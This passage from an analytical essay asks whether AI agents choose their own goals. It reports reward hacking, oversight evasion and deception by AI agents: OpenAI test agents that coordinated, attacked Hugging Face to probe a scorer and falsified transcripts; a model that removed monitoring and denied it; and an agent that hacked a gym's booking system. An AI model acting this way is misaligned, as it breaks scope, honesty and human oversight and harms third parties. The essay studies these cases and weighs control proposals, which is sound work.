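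Nothing in either study is above step 3. Both goals came from people, one through the instructions and the other through the messages or the earlier part of the instructions. Some of the drift was also due to unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini did much better when it was told clearly that it had to reinvest money it already held. If the portfolio manager had formed a goal of its own, it might, for example, have started buying shares in companies that make musical instruments when nobody in the simulation had mentioned music.

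### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The fullest outside account of what the agents were trying to achieve is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. This was too much to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI was also able to redact the report.

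Each agent had a task from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the weakness did not offer a way in.

About 1,200 agents started exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply hand it in, because they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for obtaining it the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included this check, so handing in the flag would have been enough.

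About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, writes in a summary with the same title that this was also the reason the agents gave most often in their own reasoning. Some wanted the solution to a particular task, and others wanted login details or computing infrastructure that the group could share. The agents tried hard to falsify their transcripts, but they did so with the scorer in mind and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

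Nearly all of this is step 2. An agent with the goal of passing a test determines that it needs to learn how the scorer works, and then to get access to a place where the answer might be. Login details are useful for many purposes, so the agents' pursuit of them also fits instrumental convergence. The agents could have done all of this with only the final goals they were given.

Some agents did things that are harder to explain as attempts to pass. A few took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, or deliberately ended their run, to get information for the group. Many of these had already seen a flag and so believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. They therefore had little to lose, but this does not explain why they helped the others, since an agent whose only goal was its own result had nothing to gain by it.

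A minority of the agents refused to join the attack. One agent reasoned that another was doing something malicious on Hugging Face and that it should stay out. A different agent, which had done much to start the attack, vetoed a plan to manipulate people as part of it.

### Assigned goals or acquired ones?

Fernandez Macias, who proposed refusal as the test of real agency, argues in an article for Social Europe that the incident supports his view. He says the agents were extraordinarily skilled at pursuing goals that people had given them but had almost no capacity to question those goals, even though by his account 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. He writes that real agents would have rejected the absurd assignment, and that if they had broken out at all, they would have done it to be free.

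He attributes the sacrifices to training, which had taught the models to coordinate and help one another. The same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which he takes to be random variation in a statistical system, not a stand on principle. He argues that a person who obeys an unethical order has to overcome something in themselves, whereas these systems have no goals of their own that could conflict with the order.

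He expects a real agent to try to be free, which assumes that it would have a human goal. An agent whose own goal was to pass tests would have stayed and tried to pass them. The variation between runs is also weaker evidence than he suggests. The agents had different tasks and had read different messages, so two copies of one model could have decided differently for reasons that a third copy would also have found convincing. Still, these refusals may have come from training, as chatbots' refusals do.

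OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) makes it harder to believe that the agents were just following instructions. It describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The assignment was to exploit a weakness in some software. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and many of them recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task.

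This resembles what happened in CoinRun. In reinforcement learning, a model usually gets a high score by completing its task, so training may not distinguish between wanting to complete tasks and wanting high scores. An impossible task separates the two, as moving the coin did. An agent that wanted to do what its developers asked could have reported that the task was impossible. These agents looked for another way to pass, which suggests that some of them had acquired passing as a goal. Fernandez Macias himself writes that earlier training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination, so the agents rebuilt their communication channels after OpenAI wiped them. If so, the tendency persisted in what the model had learned, even though no individual agent could have remembered it.

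According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the worst incidents by asking what "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced them. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot.

Other researchers doubt that the agents had any lasting aims. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay The Indian Express summarises, had been sceptical that more capable models would escape human control. They now acknowledge that agents have become better at exploiting weak safeguards, and that companies have been worse at basic controls than the two researchers expected. But they say the agents were still trying to complete assigned tasks, and they find little evidence so far that agents have persistent goals of their own. The same article cites Eryk Salvaggio,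 a researcher at Cambridge, who warns that words such as "scheming" and "rogue" imply intentions that the behaviour may not prove.

Developers could help decide between these readings by giving an agent an impossible task. They would tell it plainly that they want an honest report if the task cannot be done, and that a flag obtained any other way is useless to them. If the agent then reported the problem, it had probably misunderstood before what they wanted, which is a failure at step 3. If it understood what they wanted and still tried to trick the scorer, that would be good evidence of an aim acquired in training. The investigators could not run this test on the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down.

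Even the second result would put the agent no higher than step 4. It would mean that training had built in the motives of passing tests and helping the group, and that the agents had invented remarkable new tasks to serve them. To reach step 5, an agent would have had to consider whether passing was worthwhile and choose another aim. Fernandez Macias is right that the published accounts don't show an agent doing that. His inference that people had assigned every goal the agents did have is less convincing.

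### Counting incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was one of many incidents in 2026. According to a column in Mint, the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, had recorded more than 1,600 reported real-world incidents by early autumn. The Decoder mentions dozens more that METR had documented across all the major AI companies. The news agency Anadolu lists several from July and August, including three in which Anthropic's Claude models left their testing environments and one in which a Meta model broke into another company's systems during a test.

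These figures do not measure how often machines choose their own goals. The observatory counts cases in which a system ignored instructions, got round safeguards, fabricated consent or acted against its user's intentions. A system can do any of these while pursuing the goal its user gave it. The total also depends on how many agents are in use and how readily people report incidents, so a rise need not mean that any single agent has become more likely to misbehave.

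An Australian man, for example, reportedly asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. Getting a place was the man's goal. The agent chose the means, which is step 1, and used methods that he presumably would not have permitted.

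Experts disagree about how alarming such cases are but describe them similarly. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that these systems achieve the objective they were given in a way their operator did not intend, and cautioned against calling all of them rogue. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who is more worried, compared them to a genie that grants a wish too literally. He added that agents "are not trying to be malicious" and act on the understanding they have.

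Other incidents are harder to classify. Mint reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed monitoring while modifying some software, despite an instruction not to disable it. The model then denied having done so, although it had noted in its recorded reasoning that the monitoring was gone. It might have treated the monitoring as an obstacle to its task (step 2), resolved conflicting instructions badly (step 3), or acquired an aversion to being watched. Only the last would involve a motive that nobody had asked for.

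Sorting 1,600 incidents this way would require reading the agents' transcripts as well as the reports of what they did. METR estimates that its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, which covered roughly a week, used about $400,000 worth of computing.

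## Will competition make goal-choosing machines unavoidable?

None of the systems described so far chose its own final goals. One could still argue that competition will force companies and armies to build machines that do. The argument rests on three claims: agents are more useful than tools, anyone who refuses to build agents loses to rivals, and in the long run the machines that spread are the ones that look after themselves. All three could be good reasons to expect operational autonomy, but not to expect machines that choose their own final goals.

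### From tools to agents

A *tool AI* answers or calculates on request and does not act in the world on its own. Holden Karnofsky, an early defender of the idea that advanced AI could consist of tools, used Google Maps as his example. The software scores the possible routes and shows the best one to a person. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car itself.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that customers will prefer the agent. People who ask for directions want to arrive, and they would rather not do the driving. A person who has to approve every action also slows the work down. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, then by Amdahl's law the whole job speeds up by a factor of

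1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a firm buys and sells shares within fractions of a second, and a human check takes up half the time of each trade. Making the machine ten times faster would make the firm only 1.8 times faster, and further improvements to the machine could at most double the firm's original speed. The firm therefore gains more from removing the person as the machine improves.

The person may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. According to Gwern, games from about 2007 on were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

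Gwern's more original claim is that agents also learn better. Suppose a machine has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. If it can only study measurements taken at random temperatures, it will need on the order of a thousand measurements to get within a degree. If it can choose each temperature, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish after ten measurements. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself.

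Gwern concludes that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions. That is true of what an agent could achieve, but it ignores the main reason for wanting a tool, which is to avoid the damage an agent might do. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

In all of Gwern's examples, the goal comes from a user who wants to find a photograph, reach a destination or make money. A trading program that also evaluated whether money was worth making would be a worse product. Gwern adds that agents "want more agency", but this refers to more control over their own data, computation and design, which are all means to an end. Companies could still have reason to build machines that reach step 4 of the five-step scale, because a machine with a standing motive to find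 new sources of profit may be more useful than one that waits for orders. They have little reason to go further, since customers pay for progress towards their own goals.

### What happens to a company that abstains

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists races between developers and failures of coordination among the conditions that make every kind of AI risk worse. A simple game shows why such a race is hard to leave. Two companies each decide whether to keep human checks on their agents. The numbers are one company's profits, and its rival faces the same choice.

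| | Rival keeps the checks | Rival drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the checks | 4 | 0 |
| Company drops the checks | 5 | 2 |

Each company earns more by dropping the checks, whatever its rival does. So both drop them and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had kept them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that this pressure extends to the most important decisions. Faster reactions can win in markets and on battlefields, so competitors have strong reasons to hand tactical control to machines. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time, and people can compare advice from several AI systems before they choose. A car maker that lets software set its prices every minute can still take a month to decide whether to make lorries.

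This seems right about most strategic decisions today, but it may not stay true. If rival boards started to approve their machines' plans within an hour, a board that took a month would be at a disadvantage. A board that always approved the plan would also be like the chess players who only picked from the program's suggestions. Drexler has a good argument that people can keep the final say, but he doesn't show that they will use it.

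Competition also works differently when a company is deciding whether to build a machine that chooses its own final goals. Holding back puts a company at a disadvantage only if it gives up something that would have helped it. Removing human checks on an agent saves time and wages, as long as the agent keeps working for the company. Letting the agent choose its own final goals adds the risk that it will adopt some other aim, and gives the company no benefit that an equally skilled but more obedient agent wouldn't provide.

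The qualification about equal skill matters because Totschnig thinks a machine with general intelligence would reconsider its goals as a matter of course. If he is right, companies competing for general intelligence would also get machines that reconsider their goals. But the case for inevitability would then depend on his disputed view of intelligence, and competition would only make such machines arrive sooner.

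### Selection among machines

Pinker found it reassuring that machines, unlike people, have not been through natural selection. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that they are going through it now. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Web browsers meet these conditions. Users switched from Internet Explorer to Chrome, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. AI systems also meet the conditions, because companies adapt them for different purposes, base new systems on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

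Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" machines, meaning ones that behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company is more likely to keep a system that its operations depend on than one it can easily switch off.

Hendrycks makes the same argument about rules. Suppose that 99 per cent of purchasing agents follow the rule "never break the law" and 1 per cent follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The less scrupulous agents have more options and earn more, so companies copy them more often. Each round of copying multiplies the number of law-abiding agents by 1.2 and the number of others by 1.5. After 21 rounds the unscrupulous agents are in the majority, even if no company intended this. Twenty-one human generations would take centuries, but Hendrycks points out that many generations of software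 could pass in minutes.

The outcome in this example depends heavily on the agents' surroundings. If inspectors found and removed one in five of the unscrupulous agents in every round, that group would also grow by a factor of 1.2, and its share would stay at 1 per cent. Hendrycks accepts that laws and institutions can counteract selection, and that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop it. He argues that safety measures adopted by only some developers won't be enough, because others will build the machines that spread.

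Selection is a stronger reason to expect machines with unassigned goals than usefulness or rivalry is. A motive can become common without anyone wanting it, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run past the coin without anyone wanting it to. But a machine that has a motive because earlier versions sold well did not choose that motive. Selection resembles the retraining that made the laboratory's agent favor full freezers, except that it works on a whole population and needs no engineer. It would produce machines that revise their own final goals only if revising them helped machines spread. While customers decide which machines to copy, revising them is more likely to hinder that spread. For example, a cost-cutting agent that starts trying to preserve tissue samples will probably be replaced by one that keeps cutting costs.

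This protection depends on people doing the choosing. A farmer who breeds sheep for docility gets docile sheep, but sheep that escape and breed in the hills will change in other directions. Hendrycks worries that once AI systems develop new AI systems, people will lose control over the new systems' motives.

### What the laboratories report about their own research

AI companies now report how far they have moved in that direction. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised the work. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people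 still set our research priorities".

Both companies are describing themselves, and no outsider has confirmed either account. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind its figure. A company also has reasons to tell investors that its machines do a great deal and to assure regulators that people are in charge. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

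If the figures are roughly right, they support the claim that competition increases operational autonomy. AI research is one of the most competitive industries in the world, and its leading companies handed over a good deal of work to machines within months. They do not report letting machines choose what the research is for. We would expect this if companies want machines that are better at reaching the companies' own goals, but it could also mean that they have not handed over that choice yet.

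A stronger test would be for a laboratory to give a model a budget, let it decide what is worth discovering and promise not to overrule it. Neither announcement describes anything like this. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, write in *From AGI to ASI* that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows when obstacles will slow it down.

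Setting priorities also does not give people full control over the result. Suppose the staff ask for a model that is better at chemistry, and an AI system selects the training data and writes the tests. Its choices could affect the new model's motives as well as its skill at chemistry. An accidental change would give the new model a goal that nobody chose. If the system changed the motives on purpose, it would be choosing a final goal for another machine rather than for itself. According to the finality argument, it would probably try to pass on its own goal.

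### Alternatives to general agents

Even agents are less inevitable than they seem if there are other ways to get the benefits of advanced AI. Drexler's alternative is a large collection of *AI services*. In the university laboratory, one service would compare suppliers' prices, another would plan the week's experiments and a third would check the plan against safety rules, instead of one agent running the whole laboratory. Each service would deliver a limited result using limited time and resources. If the laboratory needed something new, a development service would build it under the guidance of the people who wanted it.

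Such a collection could be extremely capable without any part of it having a lasting goal. Drexler relies on the orthogonality thesis for this claim. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve the goal of translating one document by noon, and acquiring resources or protecting itself for the future would not help a translator meet that goal. The services could also speed up the development of better services, so AI technology as a whole would improve itself without any single system rewriting its own code.

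Language models have since made part of Drexler's picture look dated, because a single general model can provide hundreds of services. Companies also went on to sell agents, though Drexler had expected people to want systems that plan and act. He also asked researchers to study how evolutionary pressures might make a collection of services behave strategically. His more durable point is that agents that transform themselves without limit are optional, because a world that could build them could already get what they offer by easier means.

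Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the argument over the coffee robot, has proposed going further in removing agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories that could account for the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

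For example, the laboratory's director might ask how likely unplugging a certain freezer is to destroy samples. One theory, with a probability of 95 per cent, is that the freezer is empty, as its label says. The other, with a probability of 5 per cent, is that the label is out of date and unplugging the freezer would have an 80 per cent chance of destroying samples. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 per cent. A system that considered only the more probable theory would answer that there is no risk.

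A system that only predicts could still affect the world, since a published forecast can change an election. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have it make some predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They would also set its training objective so that nothing it caused in the real world could improve its score. They argue that more computing power would make such a system safer by bringing it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. They present the design as a research plan, not a finished system.

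In case some developers keep building agents, Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. If the director set a limit of 1 per cent, the guardrail would stop the agent from unplugging the freezer. The director would still have to choose the limit, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to raise it.

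Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a limit on what developers build. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They sort systems into five levels by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. At the first level, the model only processes text. At the second, it chooses between branches of a program. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and the researchers call the system fully autonomous if the model can do this beyond any limits set in advance.

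They reviewed products, surveys and earlier research, and compared how the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety change between levels. They found that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. An inaccurate model that only writes text produces a bad sentence, but if the same model controls many steps, its mistakes can compound. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. Their classification is based on argument rather than measurement, so it doesn't show how much risk each level adds, but the attack on Hugging Face fits it well.

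Their "full autonomy" is still operational autonomy in the terms used here. In their sample code for the highest level, the program begins with a user's request. An agent that writes its own software to satisfy that request may be very dangerous without getting past step 2. Their argument therefore applies long before a machine chooses its own goals, and a developer who followed their advice would probably never build one that does.

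### Would users turn tools into agents anyway?

The usual reply to all these proposals is that somebody will turn the tool into an agent. If a system can name the best next action, a short program can carry that action out, report the result back to the system and ask for the next one. A laboratory that already has a system giving excellent advice might be able to make this change in an afternoon.

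*Tools want to become agents* adds a subtler version of this reply. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan for cutting a laboratory's costs with the resources available. The tool is itself one of those resources, and it may be better at the job than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this honestly, without wanting power, because it was the correct answer.

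*Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI laboratories are themselves trying to build agents because customers want them and it makes business sense. It also claims that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, citing OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

These replies are convincing against the hope that everyone will be content with tools, but weaker against the guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues designed for a world that has agents in it. A user can turn a tool into an agent by wrapping it in a program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action, but the user still supplies the goal that determines which action is best. The wrapper moves the machine from answering questions to steps 1 and 2. Further training on the results could then give it motives that the user did not intend, as happened with the systems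 in the previous section.

### Technologies that people held back

People do not always build whatever is useful. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace collected cases of restraint, including human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and vaccines against group A streptococcus, which American regulators kept out of human trials for decades. Bengio and colleagues also mention precautions over geoengineering and over research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

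In one of Grace's cases, leading biologists called on their own field in 1974 to halt certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until the next year, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that allowed most of the work to resume. The halt delayed the technology and changed how people used it, but did not prevent it.

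Restraint over altering human heredity has lasted longer, even though one scientist violated it. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and no other country treated his experiment as a lead it had to match.

These cases refute a general law, but AI may not follow the same path. Few companies could have made a fortune within a year from cloned humans, and a country without them did not fear losing a war. AI agents already make money and have military uses, and they are becoming cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years, so an agreement among a few rich companies would cover a shrinking share of those able to do it.

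The comparison with human cloning works better for machines that choose their own final goals, because they too offer most buyers no obvious advantage and would frighten many people. Nobody can prevent the sale of purchasing agents, but it would be odd to conclude from this that nobody can prevent machines that choose their own final goals.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. In September, after an agent got past a network filter during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with access to tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public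 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more lasting measures: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the aim and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States would not slow down.

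The pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice and survive, despite competition. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company could hold back for five years while a rival overtook it. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses, and Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and regulation. To learn whether companies will hold back under competition, we would need a case in which a company kept holding back even though this was clearly costing it money.

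The end of a pause does not prove that restraint failed. The biologists stopped in order to agree on rules, and they resumed their experiments once they had. OpenAI has likewise promised to resume only when it is confident in additional safeguards. Neither company stopped because a machine had chosen its own final goals, so the pauses are evidence about restraint in general and bear only indirectly on Horgan's question.

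### Likely or inevitable?

An outcome is likely under present incentives if it will probably happen while companies and governments face the same rewards and penalties as now, and inevitable only if it will happen whatever they do. More capable agents with more operational autonomy are clearly likely under present incentives. The arguments from usefulness and rivalry give little reason to think that machines that choose their own final goals are likely too, and the argument from selection is mainly a reason to expect goals that nobody chose.

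The best argument for inevitability is that, given enough time, someone will build a goal-choosing machine for reasons other than profit. Bengio and colleagues note that some people would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity, and a curious researcher might build a goal-choosing machine just to see what it did. If the chance of someone building one were 2 per cent a year, the chance of it happening within 50 years would be 64 per cent. But this assumes that the yearly chance never falls. If better monitoring halved it every year, the total would never exceed about 4 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and people can influence them.

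Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. With the profits in the table above, a company's beliefs make no difference, because it does better by dropping its checks whatever it expects its rival to do. Now suppose that a company that drops its checks alone earns 3 instead of 5, because customers and regulators punish it for accidents. If q is the probability that the rival keeps its checks, a company can expect to earn 4q by keeping its own and 3q + 2(1 − q) by dropping them, so it should keep them if q is more than two thirds. Two companies will therefore keep their checks if they trust each other to do so and drop them if they expect the worst of each other, even if their customers and technology are the same in both cases.

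Anthropic has made its restraint depend on its rivals. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits either version of the game, so it does not show whether Anthropic was responding to a real trap or to an expectation it shared with its rivals. If expectations are the problem, Amodei's outside evaluators could let each company see whether the others were holding back, in addition to catching mistakes.

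## Can a task be off limits to a machine that does it well?

Horgan also asked whether humans do anything that machines should not take over. If competition pushes companies to automate whatever machines do well, anyone who wants to keep a capable machine out of a task needs a reason other than its mistakes.

### Weizenbaum and Moor

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by reflecting users' statements back to them. According to *Which tasks shouldn't we delegate to Artificial Intelligence?* (Vasquez Bronfman, 2023), Weizenbaum wanted to show psychiatrists that a machine could not really imitate a person. Many were instead delighted and hoped to use it to treat people cheaply on a large scale.

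In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make psychiatric and judicial decisions, and may even get some of them right. He still thought people should not give them such tasks, because computers would decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought human understanding depends on having a body and living among other people, so a machine's intelligence must be alien to human concerns. Wolfram similarly held that a computer outside human history would lack our purposes, but he didn't conclude that people should keep computers from making judicial decisions.

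In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) replied that Weizenbaum confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting doctor may understand a community's illnesses better than its members do, and a computer may be very good at choosing treatments for infections even though it never has one. For Moor, how well a computer decides is an empirical question, and in 1979 nobody knew the answer for most kinds of decision.

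The evidence we need before trusting a decision-maker depends on the decision. Someone who picks winning horses doesn't have to explain how, because the record is enough. A professor's grades have no such record, so we have to look at the professor's reasons. Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating bacterial infections and could show which rules had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. We could in principle come to trust a computer judge the same way, if lawyers thought its reasons were as good as a human judge's.

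Moor also rejects some plausible general rules. He would let computers make some decisions that people would like to make themselves, because saving lives can matter more than the pleasure of deciding. He would even let them make some decisions that people make better, if the work is dull or dangerous enough. He also doesn't think people must always be able to override computers. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever a person took over, it would be better to stop people from taking over.

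His one exception is that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. We judge every other decision by these goals and values, and we don't want a computer to start promoting its own welfare at our expense. Deborah Johnson (2025) objects in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that this exception can't be kept, because values are intertwined with computers' decisions. For example, a program that ranks patients for kidney transplants has to weigh a young patient's extra years of life against an older patient's longer wait. If it derives that weighting from past cases, it has set a priority between two values. Moor's exception might then cover far more decisions than he expected.

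### Performance and principle

An objection to automating a task is a *performance objection* if it disappears once the machine does the task well enough, and a *principled objection* if it remains even when the machine does the task perfectly. Weizenbaum made both kinds. His claim about unacceptable bases is principled, since he applied it to correct decisions too. Vasquez Bronfman also credits him with the advice not to give computers tasks that require wisdom, since we don't know how to make them wise. This is a performance objection, though it sounds principled, because it would no longer apply if somebody found out how to make computers wise.

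Suppose a government wants to use a machine to grade asylum claims. Researchers test it on 1,000 old claims for which later evidence showed whether the applicant had been in danger. Officials got 200 of these wrong, and the machine gets 80 wrong. One critic points out that most of its mistakes concern people from countries with few past applicants, and another complains that it can't explain its refusals. Both objections are about performance, and engineers may be able to fix both problems.

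A third critic says that the state owes someone who has fled torture a decision by a person who knows what pain is. This objection would apply even if the machine made no mistakes. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues more generally that a computer might know that torture is wrong, but only superficially, because it has never felt pain. The paper allows that a conscious computer with feelings could be different. The objection is therefore to machines without conscious feelings, and Moor had set aside computers that might count as persons.

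### Three questions for a proposed ban

Anyone who wants to keep machines out of asylum decisions should be able to say whether their reason would still hold if the machine made no errors, whether it justifies banning automation or only requiring a person to review the result, and who bears the burden of leaving the task to people.

A critic who imagines a perfect machine can cheat by defining the task so that no machine could do it. If hearing a claim means that one person listens to another, a machine can't hear one, however accurate its decisions are. The critic still has to explain why it matters to the applicant that a person listens. The opposite mistake is to dismiss performance objections because they wouldn't apply to a perfect machine. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system misread sunlight reflected off clouds and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav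 Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The risk of such errors is a performance objection, and it is a good reason not to let a computer launch missiles.

Some reasons for keeping people involved in a task justify only a certain kind of involvement. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from the bank Santander's AI lab, distinguishes four arrangements: the machine does the job alone, the machine does it under a person's supervision, the machine helps a person who makes the decisions, or the job is left to people. The proposal scores each job from 0 to 1 on several risks, and a score of 0.70 or more on any of them rules out full automation. A British loan-approval job scores about 0.85 for exposure to regulation, so the machine would decide under supervision. A branch adviser whose customers expect a human scores about 0.90 for the risk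 to public trust, so the adviser would decide with the machine's help.

These are performance objections in a broad sense, because they concern what automation would do to the bank. They would no longer apply if the law changed or customers stopped minding. But the four arrangements also help sort principled objections. An official who reviews the machine's decisions may be enough if the objection is that somebody must answer for each refusal. But if the state owes the applicant a human decision, the official has to make it, and the machine can at most advise.

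Review can also make the results worse. Suppose an official checks all 1,000 of the machine's decisions and reverses 100 of them, of which 30 were mistakes and 70 were correct. The number of wrong decisions rises from 80 to 120, which is still fewer than the officials' 200. Someone might think a human check is worth 40 extra mistakes, but they should say so openly.

Banning the machine altogether would lead to 120 more wrong decisions per thousand than letting it work alone. Some of these would send people back to danger, while the voters who dislike the machine would lose almost nothing. A parent who turns down a robot babysitter, by contrast, gives up her own free evenings. A principle can still be right when following it harms other people. Courts exclude confessions that the police got by torture, even true ones, and some of the resulting harm falls on future victims of crime. But the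 principle has to be important enough to justify the harm to others.

The government could let applicants choose between the machine and an official. Those who valued a human decision would then accept its higher risk of error. This would be fair only if asking for an official didn't count against applicants. It wouldn't satisfy a critic who thinks the state wrongs applicants by using the machine even when they agree to it.

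### What would be left for people to do?

The economist Daniel Susskind starts from a more extreme case, in which machines do every economically useful task more productively than people. He argues that economic, preference and moral limits could still leave people with paid work.

The economic limit comes from comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or answer 20 letters, while a clerk can check 4 invoices or answer 2 letters. The machine is better at both, but in the time each takes to answer a letter, the machine could check five invoices and the clerk only two. If the clerk spends the hour answering 2 letters instead of checking 4 invoices, the machine has time to check 10 more invoices. The office then answers the same number of letters and checks 6 more invoices.

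Leaving the clerk idle is therefore wasteful, but that doesn't guarantee a living wage. The machine could take six minutes to answer the 2 letters that take the clerk an hour. If an hour of machine time costs $1, no employer would pay the clerk more than 10 cents an hour. Susskind himself warns that wages might collapse in such a world. The economic limit also gives no reason why any particular task *should* stay human, since it would move people to whatever work machines are relatively worst at.

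Preference limits arise because customers sometimes care about how something is done as well as the result. They may want handmade furniture, or someone at a deathbed who feels their suffering rather than merely recognising it. Susskind doubts that such preferences would hold no matter how good the alternative became. People may prefer a human doctor now, but perhaps not if a machine were much better at finding tumours. They might even come to prefer things made by machines.

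Moral limits apply where people believe that a human *ought* to do the task, whatever customers prefer. Susskind thinks these limits are secure only if the moral theory behind them ignores outcomes. If outcomes count at all, he argues, machines will eventually do the task so well that their results outweigh the value of having a human do it.

That doesn't follow for tasks where the possible gains are limited. A machine that decided asylum claims perfectly would prevent 200 wrong decisions in every thousand, and no machine could prevent more. It could also save money and time, but no more than the officials now use. Someone who values a human decision more than all these gains can take outcomes seriously and still reject the machine.

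The preference limit, like the moral limit, still applies when a machine does the task perfectly, so the distinction between performance and principle isn't enough to tell them apart. They differ in whom they apply to. My preference for a human tailor gives me a reason to hire one, but no reason to stop you from buying a suit made by a robot.

### Which occupations people would keep human

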